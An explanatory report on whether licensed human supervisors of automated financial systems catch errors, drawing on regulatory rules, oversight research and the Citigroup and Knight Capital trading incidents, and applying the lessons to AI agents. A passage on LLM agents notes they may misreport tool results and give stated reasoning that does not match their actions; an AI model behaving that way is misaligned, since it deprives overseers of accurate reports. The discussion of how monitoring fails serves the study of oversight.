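# Does certified human supervision of automated advisors translate into meaningful oversight of AI agents?

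## What is certified supervision, and what would make it meaningful?

Certified supervision means having a licensed, registered or certified person oversee an activity and holding that person responsible for how it goes. Finance has relied on it for decades. Over time, firms handed much of the work to automated advisors, which are software that recommends or makes financial decisions. Certified supervisors now watch trading algorithms or approve portfolios that a program has proposed. Policymakers and companies want human overseers for AI agents too, and the record in finance bears on whether a certified person overseeing software stops its mistakes.

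Online investment advice in Canada is an example of certified supervision. *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice* (2015), a notice from the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body of the country's provincial and territorial regulators, describes the process. A new client fills in an online questionnaire about their circumstances and tolerance for risk. A well-designed form will not let the client finish while two answers conflict, such as a low tolerance for risk and a wish for maximum growth. In most cases, software then assigns the client an investor profile and proposes a matching model portfolio. An advising representative registered with the regulator checks the profile against the answers and decides whether the portfolio suits the client, usually after speaking to them. The firm then keeps the client's money in line with the approved portfolio.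 The notice was still in effect in July 2026, with no proposed amendments.

Suppose a client is 63, plans to retire in two years, and reports a high tolerance for risk. The form flags no contradiction, and the software proposes a portfolio made up mostly of shares. A representative who reads the answers together may well object. Another glances at the profile, sees that the portfolio matches it, and clicks "approve". If the proposal had been sound, both would have approved it, and the firm's records would look the same for each.

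### Automated advisors and AI agents

In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price and size of the orders it sends to an exchange, often far faster than a person could read one. The supervisor therefore rarely approves individual orders, but agrees to the strategy and its limits beforehand, watches positions and alerts during the day, and can switch the program off. A limit may be a hard block, which the user cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning the user can click past.

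Robo-advice automates a financial adviser's work for ordinary savers. It uses a client's answers about goals and risk to build a portfolio, then maintains it. Human involvement varies widely. The CSA called the Canadian services hybrids and contrasted them with American robo-advisers, which may serve clients with little or no involvement by a registered representative. Decisions are slow by trading standards, and a day's delay usually costs the client little.

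An automated credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender uses the estimate to accept, refuse or price a loan. A loan officer may review every case, only borderline ones, or only those where the applicant complains. Mistakes are hard to spot. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers of credit scores often lack a natural baseline for judging them. And when a lender wrongly refuses someone, it never sees the repayment that would have revealed the error.

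An LLM agent is a system that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to plan and take actions through tools. It may search files, run code, send messages or make payments, often over many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why an agent is harder to supervise than a system that outputs a single score. Plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can read them properly. The agent may misreport what a tool returned, and its stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions it might take. The overseer is often just the user, who wants the job finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe.

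### When the review happens

Much depends on what happens if the supervisor does nothing, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its classification on this. The person is a "gate" if the software cannot proceed without their consent, and a "switch" if it proceeds unless somebody intervenes. The two can look almost the same on screen. A box that waits for a click is a gate, while a box that waits thirty seconds for a veto is a switch. But a supervisor who has left the room blocks everything as a gate and lets everything through as a switch.

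A gate requires a person to approve each action before it happens. The Canadian representative has this role, as does a user whose agent asks permission to run a command. On paper, this is the strongest form of supervision because no harm can occur without consent, but it is also the most laborious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends choosing checkpoints by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Where a checkpoint is placed then determines what a reviewer can find. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in one of the commands that follow.

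On the trading desk, the supervisor monitors the system and can stop it. This arrangement scales better because the supervisor acts only when something looks wrong, but it works only if there is time to act. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot intervene and can only adjust the braking settings beforehand. They treat such advance limits as a separate kind of control, because the person judges whether the range of permitted actions is narrow enough and never sees the individual action.

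A supervisor may also review samples afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, describes tutors who read logs of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. Sampling suits high volumes, but the EDPS objects that the harm may already have happened and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. Sampling can still reveal a fault in time to correct the software for later cases.

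Review on appeal begins when the affected person objects. European law gives people a right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* observes that the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. An appeal also protects only those who learn of the decision and respond. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency that sent questionnaires to mailboxes people frequently did not check. When people did not answer, the system charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. This large difference favours human review, although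 the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with, and reviewed accusations were still wrong almost half the time.

### What counts as meaningful

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a formality. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also judges oversight by its results, treating it as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the overseer, who needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over his or her own conduct (including the ability to keep paying attention), and intentions that fit the role.

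Oversight is meaningful if it measurably changes outcomes, because somebody notices an error, understands it and stops it in time. This standard is stricter than checking for a stop button, training and reasonable working hours, and it is more useful, since a supervisor can appear to have all three and still miss most errors. The advantage of those checks is that a regulator can make them before a system goes live, whereas results take time to accumulate.

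Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to refusal. The EDPS's example of misplaced incentives, Robodebt, fits this definition. Under this Australian scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but performance targets favoured volume and many employees processed notices without proper review. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A clerk with a quota may distrust the software and still approve its output, and a conscientious reviewer may spend ten minutes on a case without looking beyond the evidence the software presented.

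A high rate of agreement with the software does not prove either failing. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. If the system was right 95 percent of the time, ideal reviewers would have agreed with it just as often. Airport security uses a better test, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and records whether the screener reacts. A firm can test its reviewers in the same way by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in their queues. This lets it measure the detection rate, the share of harmful decisions that a reviewer stops when shown them. Its counterpart is the false alarm rate, the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly stops.

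Two further measures, review latency and the staffing ratio, describe the conditions supervisors work under. Review latency is the time from a decision or alert to an effective human intervention, and it should be compared with the time before the damage becomes irreversible. The staffing ratio is the number of clients, decisions or agents for each supervisor. The CSA asks online advisers to have a "sufficient number" of representatives as they grow but gives no figure. The figure matters because it limits the time available for each review. A reviewer with 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each if they take no breaks.

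### How much harm a supervisor prevents

These quantities combine into a single measure:

**Share of harm prevented = share of harmful decisions reviewed × detection rate × chance the reviewer acts × chance the action comes in time**

Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one. Detection here means recognising the harmful decision. In most experiments, participants who recognise a harmful decision also stop it, because they lose nothing by rejecting it, but at work a reviewer may spot a problem and let it go ahead. The formula also gives all harmful decisions equal weight. Where losses differ widely, as in trading, the weights should be proportional to the losses.

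Take a firm whose supervisor reviews every decision, recognises 60 percent of the harmful ones, acts on 90 percent of those, and acts in time in half of the cases:

1.0 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27

Out of 100 harmful decisions, the supervisor sees all 100, recognises 60, acts on 54 and prevents the damage in 27. The firm can truthfully state that a human reviews every decision, yet 73 of the 100 still cause damage. If heavy spending on training made detection perfect, the supervisor would still prevent the damage in only 45 cases, because half of the interventions would come too late. Eliminating the delay without improving detection would raise the number to 54. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at the four steps, so it can never exceed the lowest of them. Even if every step had a 90 percent success rate, the supervisor would prevent the damage in only about 66 percent of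 cases.

The same reasoning applies to sampling. If reviewers check a random 5 percent of decisions before they take effect, they can directly prevent at most 5 percent of the harm. Choosing risky cases instead of random ones raises that limit, because reviewers may then see far more than 5 percent of the harmful decisions.

Safety engineers have long calculated in this way. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, describe a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed for estimating how often people in a nuclear plant will fail at a necessary action. The probability of failure is

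P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

where P<sub>c</sub> is the chance that people fail to detect the problem, understand it, decide correctly, carry out the action or coordinate between teams, and P<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the action needs more time than there is. Success thus requires both terms in brackets, multiplied together. Time pressure, which makes people more prone to error, counts toward P<sub>c</sub>. The NRC accepts the method as support for its regulatory decisions.

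In the chemical industry, equipment can limit how reliable human supervision is. An alarm that prompts an operator to act can fail because of the equipment or because of the person. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the equipment alone contributed a failure probability of 4.5 percent, or 2.4 percent with safety-rated hardware. Even a perfect operator could not bring such an alarm's failure probability down to the 1 percent that a stricter safety grade requires. Generally, though, the operator's ability to detect, diagnose and respond in time mattered more than the hardware.

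The formula doesn't account for false alarms, so a supervisor who promptly rejected everything would score 100 percent. The false alarm rate therefore has to be reported alongside the score. If 10 decisions in 1,000 are harmful, and a reviewer stops 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the sound ones, the reviewer stops 6 harmful decisions and about 50 sound ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The factors in the formula are also not independent in practice, because a firm that sends more cases to the same reviewer leaves less time for each, which may lower the detection rate.

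### Purposes other than prevention

Preventing harm is only one reason to have a person supervise a machine. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers might want a human to fill, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down, taking responsibility, and preserving jobs. A regulator may want a human in some of these roles even though they do nothing for accuracy.

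Accountability gives an injured client somebody to complain about and a regulator somebody to discipline. It may also make the supervisor more careful, which should show up in the detection rate. But the blame can also fall on someone who had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from operators in this position, who absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One example is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. According to Crootof and colleagues, the notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering the ship. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system, although it later decided to replace the touchscreen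 controls.

A hearing serves the person affected by the decision. A borrower whom a model has refused may want to explain a gap in earnings to a person, and may value the conversation even if the refusal stands. Legal compliance is a separate purpose. Canadian rules make a registered person responsible for the suitability of each client's investments, whether or not software created the portfolio. A file with an approval for every client helps the firm demonstrate that it followed the procedure, but it does not show how many unsuitable portfolios the representative rejected.

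A supervisor who prevents very little harm may still do all of this, and a legislature could reasonably decide that it is worth paying for. Crootof and colleagues object that policymakers rarely specify which role they have in mind, so nobody can judge whether the human has succeeded in it.

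## What does a supervisor's licence show?

Securities regulators are unusually specific about who may supervise what. In the United States, people must pass examinations before they can supervise stock traders. In Britain, firms must certify each employee who approves a trading algorithm. But "certification" in these rules can refer to at least four things: a person's knowledge, a person's fitness for a role, a firm's controls, or the software itself.

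| Subject of the certificate | Example | Basis | Frequency | Closest thing to a test of catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge | US registration of supervisors and algorithm designers | Examination | Once, then continuing education | Questions about rules and trading practice |
| A person's fitness | UK certification for algorithmic trading | Employer's assessment | Yearly | Whatever the employer chooses to examine |
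| A firm's controls | Chief executive's certificate under the US market access rule | Documented internal review | Yearly | A review of whether the controls work overall |
| The software | UK testing of trading algorithms | Technical tests | Before deployment and after substantial changes | Tests of the software, without the supervisor |

None of these four arrangements requires a firm to test the people who supervise its software by planting errors for them to catch, the way airports test their X-ray screeners.

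### Knowledge of the rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, calls registered supervisors principals. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to put a suitably registered principal in charge of each type of business and give that person the authority to do the job. Under *1220. Registration Categories*, most new principals must qualify for a representative's licence, the ordinary licence for securities work, and pass the General Securities Principal examination. Those who supervise trading must qualify as securities traders and pass the same examination.

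The supervision rule also governs how principals work. Firms must make reasonable efforts to determine that their supervisors have the right experience or training. With exceptions for small firms and the most senior executives, supervisors may not oversee their own activities or depend for their pay on the people they supervise. When a principal reviews correspondence, the record must identify the reviewer, the item, the date and any action on a significant problem. The rule also states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." This prohibits one kind of rubber-stamping, but the required record would not reveal that a reviewer had only skimmed. Firms must also test their supervisory procedures when they inspect certain offices. They could plant errors to see whether supervisors catch them, but the rule does not require this or set a detection rate that supervisors must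 reach.

FINRA extended registration to the makers of trading algorithms on 30 January 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. Anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or convertible debt must register as a securities trader, as must anyone who supervises that work from day to day. In a Federal Register notice (2016), FINRA said it had seen algorithms trade manipulatively and send orders that broke the rules, and it thought better education could prevent some of this. It noted that some designers might claim they did not need to know their firm's legal obligations. Registration would give them a "basic level of familiarity" with those obligations, to the same standard as an ordinary trader.

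FINRA also had the more ambitious aim of ensuring that each firm had someone who understood both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the finished product would comply. The examination is a weak test of that. According to FINRA's *Series 57 Outline*, it consists of 50 multiple-choice questions, 41 on trading activities and nine on records, reporting and settlement. FINRA's *Series 57* page describes the standard as that of an entry-level trader. A good score is evidence that a candidate knows, for example, when an order needs a short-sale mark, but much weaker evidence that the candidate would notice an algorithm omitting the mark during busy trading.

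The Federal Register notice lets a firm assign its lead developer to a registered trader outside the developer's usual reporting line, so the supervisor may know the market well but be unable to read the code. Switching the supplier of an algorithm's data generally does not count as a significant modification, although bad data can make sound code trade badly. A firm that buys an algorithm off the shelf needs no registered designer, but the employee who monitors it must be registered. The registration requirement does not cover software that recommends portfolios but cannot place orders. Under the same wording, an LLM agent would count as an algorithmic trading strategy if it generated orders for shares, but not if it only suggested trades to a person.

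### Fitness in the employer's judgement

Britain relies more on the employer. Under *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, employees may perform certain functions only if they hold a certificate from their own firm. The regime is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which requires the firm to be satisfied that the person is fit and proper, and limits each certificate to twelve months.

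One of these functions is algorithmic trading. The FCA applies it to people who approve deploying or amending an algorithm, manage the monitoring of its compliance, or decide whether it complies. This applies whether the firm wrote the algorithm or bought it. An employer's yearly assessment can consider things that an examination cannot, such as how a person handled last year's incidents. But the definition of the function does not require an examination or practical exercise, and the employer is judging its own staff.

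When employees at several levels sign off the same aspect of an algorithm, the FCA's guidance ordinarily treats only the most senior as having approved it. But if the firm's procedures do not require that person to review the junior employee's decision in detail, both count as approvers. The FCA sensibly keeps the person who examined the algorithm within the regime, but it also accepts that a certified senior person may approve an algorithm without examining it closely.

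Automation can also take a job out of the regime. A separate FCA function covers staff who deal with clients, but it excludes those who have no scope to decide what should be done and whose work requires no significant technical skill. According to the guidance, this probably excludes simple or largely automated roles. An employee who only passes on a program's recommendations may therefore need no certificate under that function. This makes some sense, because such an employee exercises no judgement to certify, but a firm that automates the judgement may also lose the certified person who would have questioned it.

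Certified staff have not guaranteed good controls. *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms' Risk Controls Under the Microscope* (Kirui, 2025) reports on an FCA review of ten firms that trade on their own account. The FCA found progress since 2018 but also shortcomings in compliance expertise, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. By then the certification function for algorithmic trading was more than six years old. The review assessed firms, not individual certificate holders, and the shortcomings might have been worse without the certification regime.

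### Certifying a process or a system

The third kind of certificate concerns a firm's controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to trading venues. Its adopting release, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires a firm to review its market-access business at least once a year and document the review. The text in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5* requires the chief executive to certify annually that the firm's risk controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

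The certificate puts the firm's most powerful person, the chief executive, on record, which may help a compliance department get money for better controls. The review is meant to assure the controls' "overall effectiveness", so a careful firm might use it to rehearse a runaway algorithm and time its staff's response, but the rule doesn't require this. The chief executive doesn't have to conduct the review personally, and may sign on the basis of reports from people who relied on reports from others. Knight Capital, whose trading software ran out of control in 2012, had a chief executive's certificate for that year, though it was defective.

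The fourth kind examines the software. *Testing and deployment of trading algorithms systems and strategies*, part of the UK's technical standard for algorithmic trading, requires firms to establish testing methods before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists further duties under the same standard, including a yearly self-assessment, stress tests under extreme market conditions and a kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects more independence at the firms it supervises. Its *Testing and deployment* calls for a competent team that did not help develop the code, and for documentation of any material differences between the test environment and live trading.

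Tests of this kind examine the source of the harm more directly than a trader's examination does. They can show, for instance, that a limit blocks an oversized order. Another advantage is that the PRA wants firms to test and approve any variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm, whereas an American trader's registration continues unchanged when the firm replaces the software the trader supervises. But software tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Human supervisors are supposed to deal with the rest, and a passed software test is no evidence that they can.

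### The case for licensing people

A licence has three advantages that a software test lacks. First, it sets a minimum of knowledge, so a person who sees an illegal order has some chance of recognising it. Second, it ties the decision to a named person. The National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration* notes that registration gave FINRA disciplinary authority over people who create or modify a non-compliant algorithm. A developer who could lose the right to work in the industry has a reason to object, which an ordinary employee may not have. Third, the supervision rule gives principals formal authority and some protection from the people they oversee, both of which a junior employee who spots the same problem may lack.

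There is good evidence that the content of a qualifying exam can affect later conduct. In 2010 the exam for American investment advisers began to cover rules and ethics less and technical material more. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

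Comparing advisers within a single employer matters because badly run firms may both hire differently and tolerate more misconduct. The comparison does not remove every difference between people who qualified at different times, but the study concludes that neither selection into the qualification nor knowledge of specific rules fully explains the result. Advisers' sense of acceptable conduct seems to have changed. Andrew Sutherland, a co-author of the study, suggested to MIT Sloan that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and makes misconduct psychologically harder.

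In an earlier version of the paper, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2019) found that advisers who had passed the ethics-heavy version of the exam were more likely to leave employers during a scandal, and that such departures predicted future scandals. This finding is closer to supervision, because people willing to leave a job over misconduct may also be willing to refuse an approval. However, leaving does not stop the harm, and it can deprive a firm of the people most inclined to object.

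The study gives only limited support for licensing the supervisors of software. Everyone in it had passed an examination, so it compares two versions of a licence and does not estimate the effect of having one. It also measures the advisers' own misconduct, which they avoid by resisting temptation, whereas a supervisor with good intentions may still miss a program's mistake. The 2010 change put honesty and technical skill in competition, because technical questions replaced ethics questions. An examination that produces more honest advisers might therefore prepare them less well to find a fault in a model, but the study does not measure this.

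### From knowing the rules to catching errors

Of the four factors that determine how much harm a supervisor prevents, a licence can plausibly improve recognition, at least of violations that an examination covers. Personal accountability and formal authority may make the supervisor more likely to act, but neither gives the supervisor more time or increases the number of decisions they see.

The FINRA rule is lenient on both of those points. It requires a principal to review all of a firm's securities transactions, but FINRA allows a risk-based system in which the principal examines only some of them in detail, and at high volumes there is little alternative. Supervision then depends partly on the filter that selects those transactions, because the principal can't apply their knowledge to a harmful trade that the filter misses. The rule does tell firms to consider whether a principal has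 "the capacity and time" to supervise, but only when one on-site principal covers several offices. It sets no limit on how many people, trades or algorithms a principal may supervise.

If a principal examines only a tenth of harmful orders in detail, recognises half of those as harmful and stops every one recognised, they stop 5 of every 100 harmful orders. Training that raises the recognition rate to 70 percent would increase that to 7.

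Knowing the rules also helps a supervisor catch some errors more than others. An unmarked short sale breaks a rule that a registered trader has studied, and the breach is visible in the order. An algorithm that keeps buying because its price data have frozen may send thousands of orders that each look proper. To catch this error, the supervisor has to notice an odd pattern, doubt the program and work out what is wrong while the position grows. The licensing rules are based on the assumption that expertise helps in such situations, and experiments on automation bias test whether it does.

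FINRA's advertising records are rare evidence of what licensed reviewers let through. A principal must approve material for retail investors before the firm files it with FINRA, whose staff then check it again. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that for 2023 to 2025, staff found violations of the standards in 24 percent of the 4,501 items filed before first use and 10 percent of the 172,898 items filed afterwards. A qualified principal should already have approved each of these roughly 18,000 items.

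These are not detection rates, because the notice doesn't include the number of faulty drafts that principals stopped. Suppose principals receive 900 sound drafts and 100 faulty ones and approve them all. Ten percent of the approved drafts are faulty, and the detection rate is zero. Now suppose they receive 500 of each, approve every sound draft and stop 444 of the faulty ones. About 10 percent of the approved drafts are still faulty, but the detection rate is 89 percent. A firm could tell these cases apart only by keeping its rejected drafts or by adding drafts with known errors to the queue.

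The figures do show that the same class of licence can accompany very different results. Firms in their first year filed 1,295 items, and 69 percent of them broke the standards. The rate was 13 percent for material comparing the performance of investment funds, which firms also had to file before use. New firms may have less experienced principals, weaker procedures or worse drafts. Whatever the cause, an investor learns little from a registered principal's approval without also knowing something about the firm.

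FINRA now proposes to end the requirement that a principal approve each such item before use, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated material. Firms would decide which categories need prior approval, and would have to train staff, monitor the rest and keep evidence that their procedures work in practice. In terms of the formula, principals would review a smaller share of the harmful items but might recognise more of those they saw, so they could catch more or fewer overall. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection. Its own staff check much of the material later, but in 2025 they took an average of 15 business days to review items already in use, long enough for many investors to have acted on a misleading one.

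In *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, a response to the proposal, Gupta rejects the choice between prior approval and risk-based review. Gupta, who works in quantitative finance and model risk, argues that the important question is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces the material. Firms would then need evidence about the system's behaviour rather than the approver's credentials, and behaviour is easier to test repeatedly. Someone would still have to decide whether that evidence is good enough, and a knowledgeable person with the authority to refuse is a reasonable candidate.

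FINRA's advice on AI agents also concentrates on controls. Its *GenAI* guidance for 2026 applies the existing supervision rules to agents and suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. It proposes no new examination for the people who would oversee agents. In January 2026 Greg Ruppert, a senior executive at FINRA, warned that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the next edition of FINRA's yearly oversight report, which suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. The report also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, which would prevent a harmful trade even if the supervisor noticed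 nothing wrong.

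## Can people stop a trading algorithm in time?

Regulators who investigated Citigroup and Knight Capital documented which bad orders automatic limits stopped and which ones human supervisors stopped, sometimes with timings to the second.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Both British regulators fined Citigroup's London broker over this incident. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) contains a detailed timeline, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the firm's earlier trading errors.

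It was a public holiday in Britain, but many European exchanges were open. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader planned to offset part of the resulting risk by selling European shares worth $58 million. A spreadsheet tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the trade directly into the firm's order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

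The trader checked the size of the basket. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 per unit, and the field that normally displayed the basket's value showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed the limits the basket had broken. Some were hard blocks, which cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could override. These applied to single orders above $50 million, to orders above 30 percent of a share's average daily trading volume, and to baskets above $100 million in total. The pop-up contained 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total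 size was at the bottom of the list, and it did not give the total because of the missing data. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second, much shorter pop-up then asked the trader to confirm the remaining 291 orders and gave their total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended trade. The trader clicked "OK". Poor design explains the first click better than the second, because the second pop-up showed the correct total. Habit may have played a part. The PRA reports that after a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader said the limit pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits.

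A person had made the mistake up to this point, and the algorithm that received the orders followed its instructions. Supervision of the orders failed next. The trading system rejected seven orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and closed markets. At 08:56:40 it began to process the other 284, worth $189 billion, with an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and spreads them over the day. Within six seconds the system had generated an alert for each of the 284 orders, because every one exceeded $25 million.

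The alerts went to a screen that a specialist desk normally watched. That desk was short of staff because of planned leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually handled orders from outside clients. According to the PRA, a member of the covering desk was responsible for the screen, which showed that all the alerts came from a single trader. The covering desk didn't escalate any of them.

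Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4 percent. Staff on the covering desk noticed the fall and, while dealing with clients' questions, phoned the firm's trading desks and consulted newswires to find the cause. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from Citigroup, although the explanation was on a screen they were supposed to be monitoring.

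A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out most of the relevant alerts. The regulators' two notices are inconsistent about which alerts these were. Some passages in both notices refer to information alerts, which announced large incoming orders. Others refer to suspension alerts, which the trading system issued when it paused an order for sending messages too fast. The numbers fit the suspension alerts better. The filter removed 226 alerts and let eight through, which matches the PRA's count of 234 suspension alerts, whereas there were 284 information alerts.

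The trader noticed the error by chance at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. A risk report should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, and the figure was growing fast. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, and it lost $48 million.

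The monitoring team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, so the team followed up four hours later.

Just under 14 minutes passed between the first alerts and the cancellation, and the firm sold about $100 million of shares per minute on average during that time. If the sales had run at a steady pace and the covering desk had stopped the orders two minutes after the alerts appeared, the total would have been around $200 million.

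### What the limits stopped and what people stopped

The FCA's figures make it possible to follow almost all of the $444 billion:

| Protection | Automatic or human | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | Automatic | $248 billion |
| Trader's response to the two pop-ups | Human | Nothing |
| Orders the trading system rejected | Automatic | $7 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | Automatic | $163 billion |
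| Covering desk | Human | Nothing |
| Monitoring team | Human | Nothing |
| Trader's cancellation | Human | Up to $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | – | $1.4 billion |

Automatic protections stopped $418 billion, or 94 percent of the total. The trader's cancellation stopped most of the rest, and the two groups of people whose job was to monitor the orders stopped nothing.

These percentages overstate in some respects what the automatic limits achieved. Citigroup could never have sold $444 billion of shares in a day. The FCA found that a limit of 95 percent of average daily volume would have blocked every order in the basket, so each order was close to or above a normal day's trading in that share. The table therefore shows order sizes, and the losses avoided were far smaller. The $7 billion was partly luck, since some of those markets happened to be closed. The suspensions were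 also provisional, because staff on the monitoring desk were authorized to release the orders. Most of the suspended orders had already partly traded before the system stopped them.

But the trader had time to intervene only because the algorithm was spreading the sales over a whole day. If the trader had chosen to sell everything immediately, cancelling 14 minutes later would have achieved much less.

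### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

At Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, the fault was in the software itself. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong, though Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. No colleague checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and never retested Power Peg.

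When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 orders from small investors into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault.

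Knight's staff received a warning well before the losses began. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that named the order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The SEC concluded that the emails gave Knight a potential opportunity to fix the problem before trading started. Staff had almost an hour and a half to act, so a faster reviewer would not have helped unless someone had also been responsible for reading the emails.

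After the market opened, senior staff noticed an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their main risk-monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. On busy days it also ran late and gave inaccurate reports. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

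Suspecting the new code, they then removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight were now sending unwanted orders.

Knight's staff detected a problem but did not understand it, and they tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They could have stopped the losses without understanding the fault by disconnecting the router from the market, but Knight had no procedure telling them when to do that. The SEC criticised the lack of one. It may be the most important instruction for a supervisor of fast software, because a person who has to diagnose a fault before stopping the system will take longer than one who may stop it first.

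According to the order, the chief executive's certificate for 2012 was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the market access rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error. Better wording would not have stopped the router, and the more serious weakness was that the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

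### When people intervened successfully

Enforcement records can't show how often supervisors succeed, because regulators rarely investigate when a trader catches a mistake in ten seconds. But the PRA examined four years of trading at Citigroup and described two earlier faults that people corrected.

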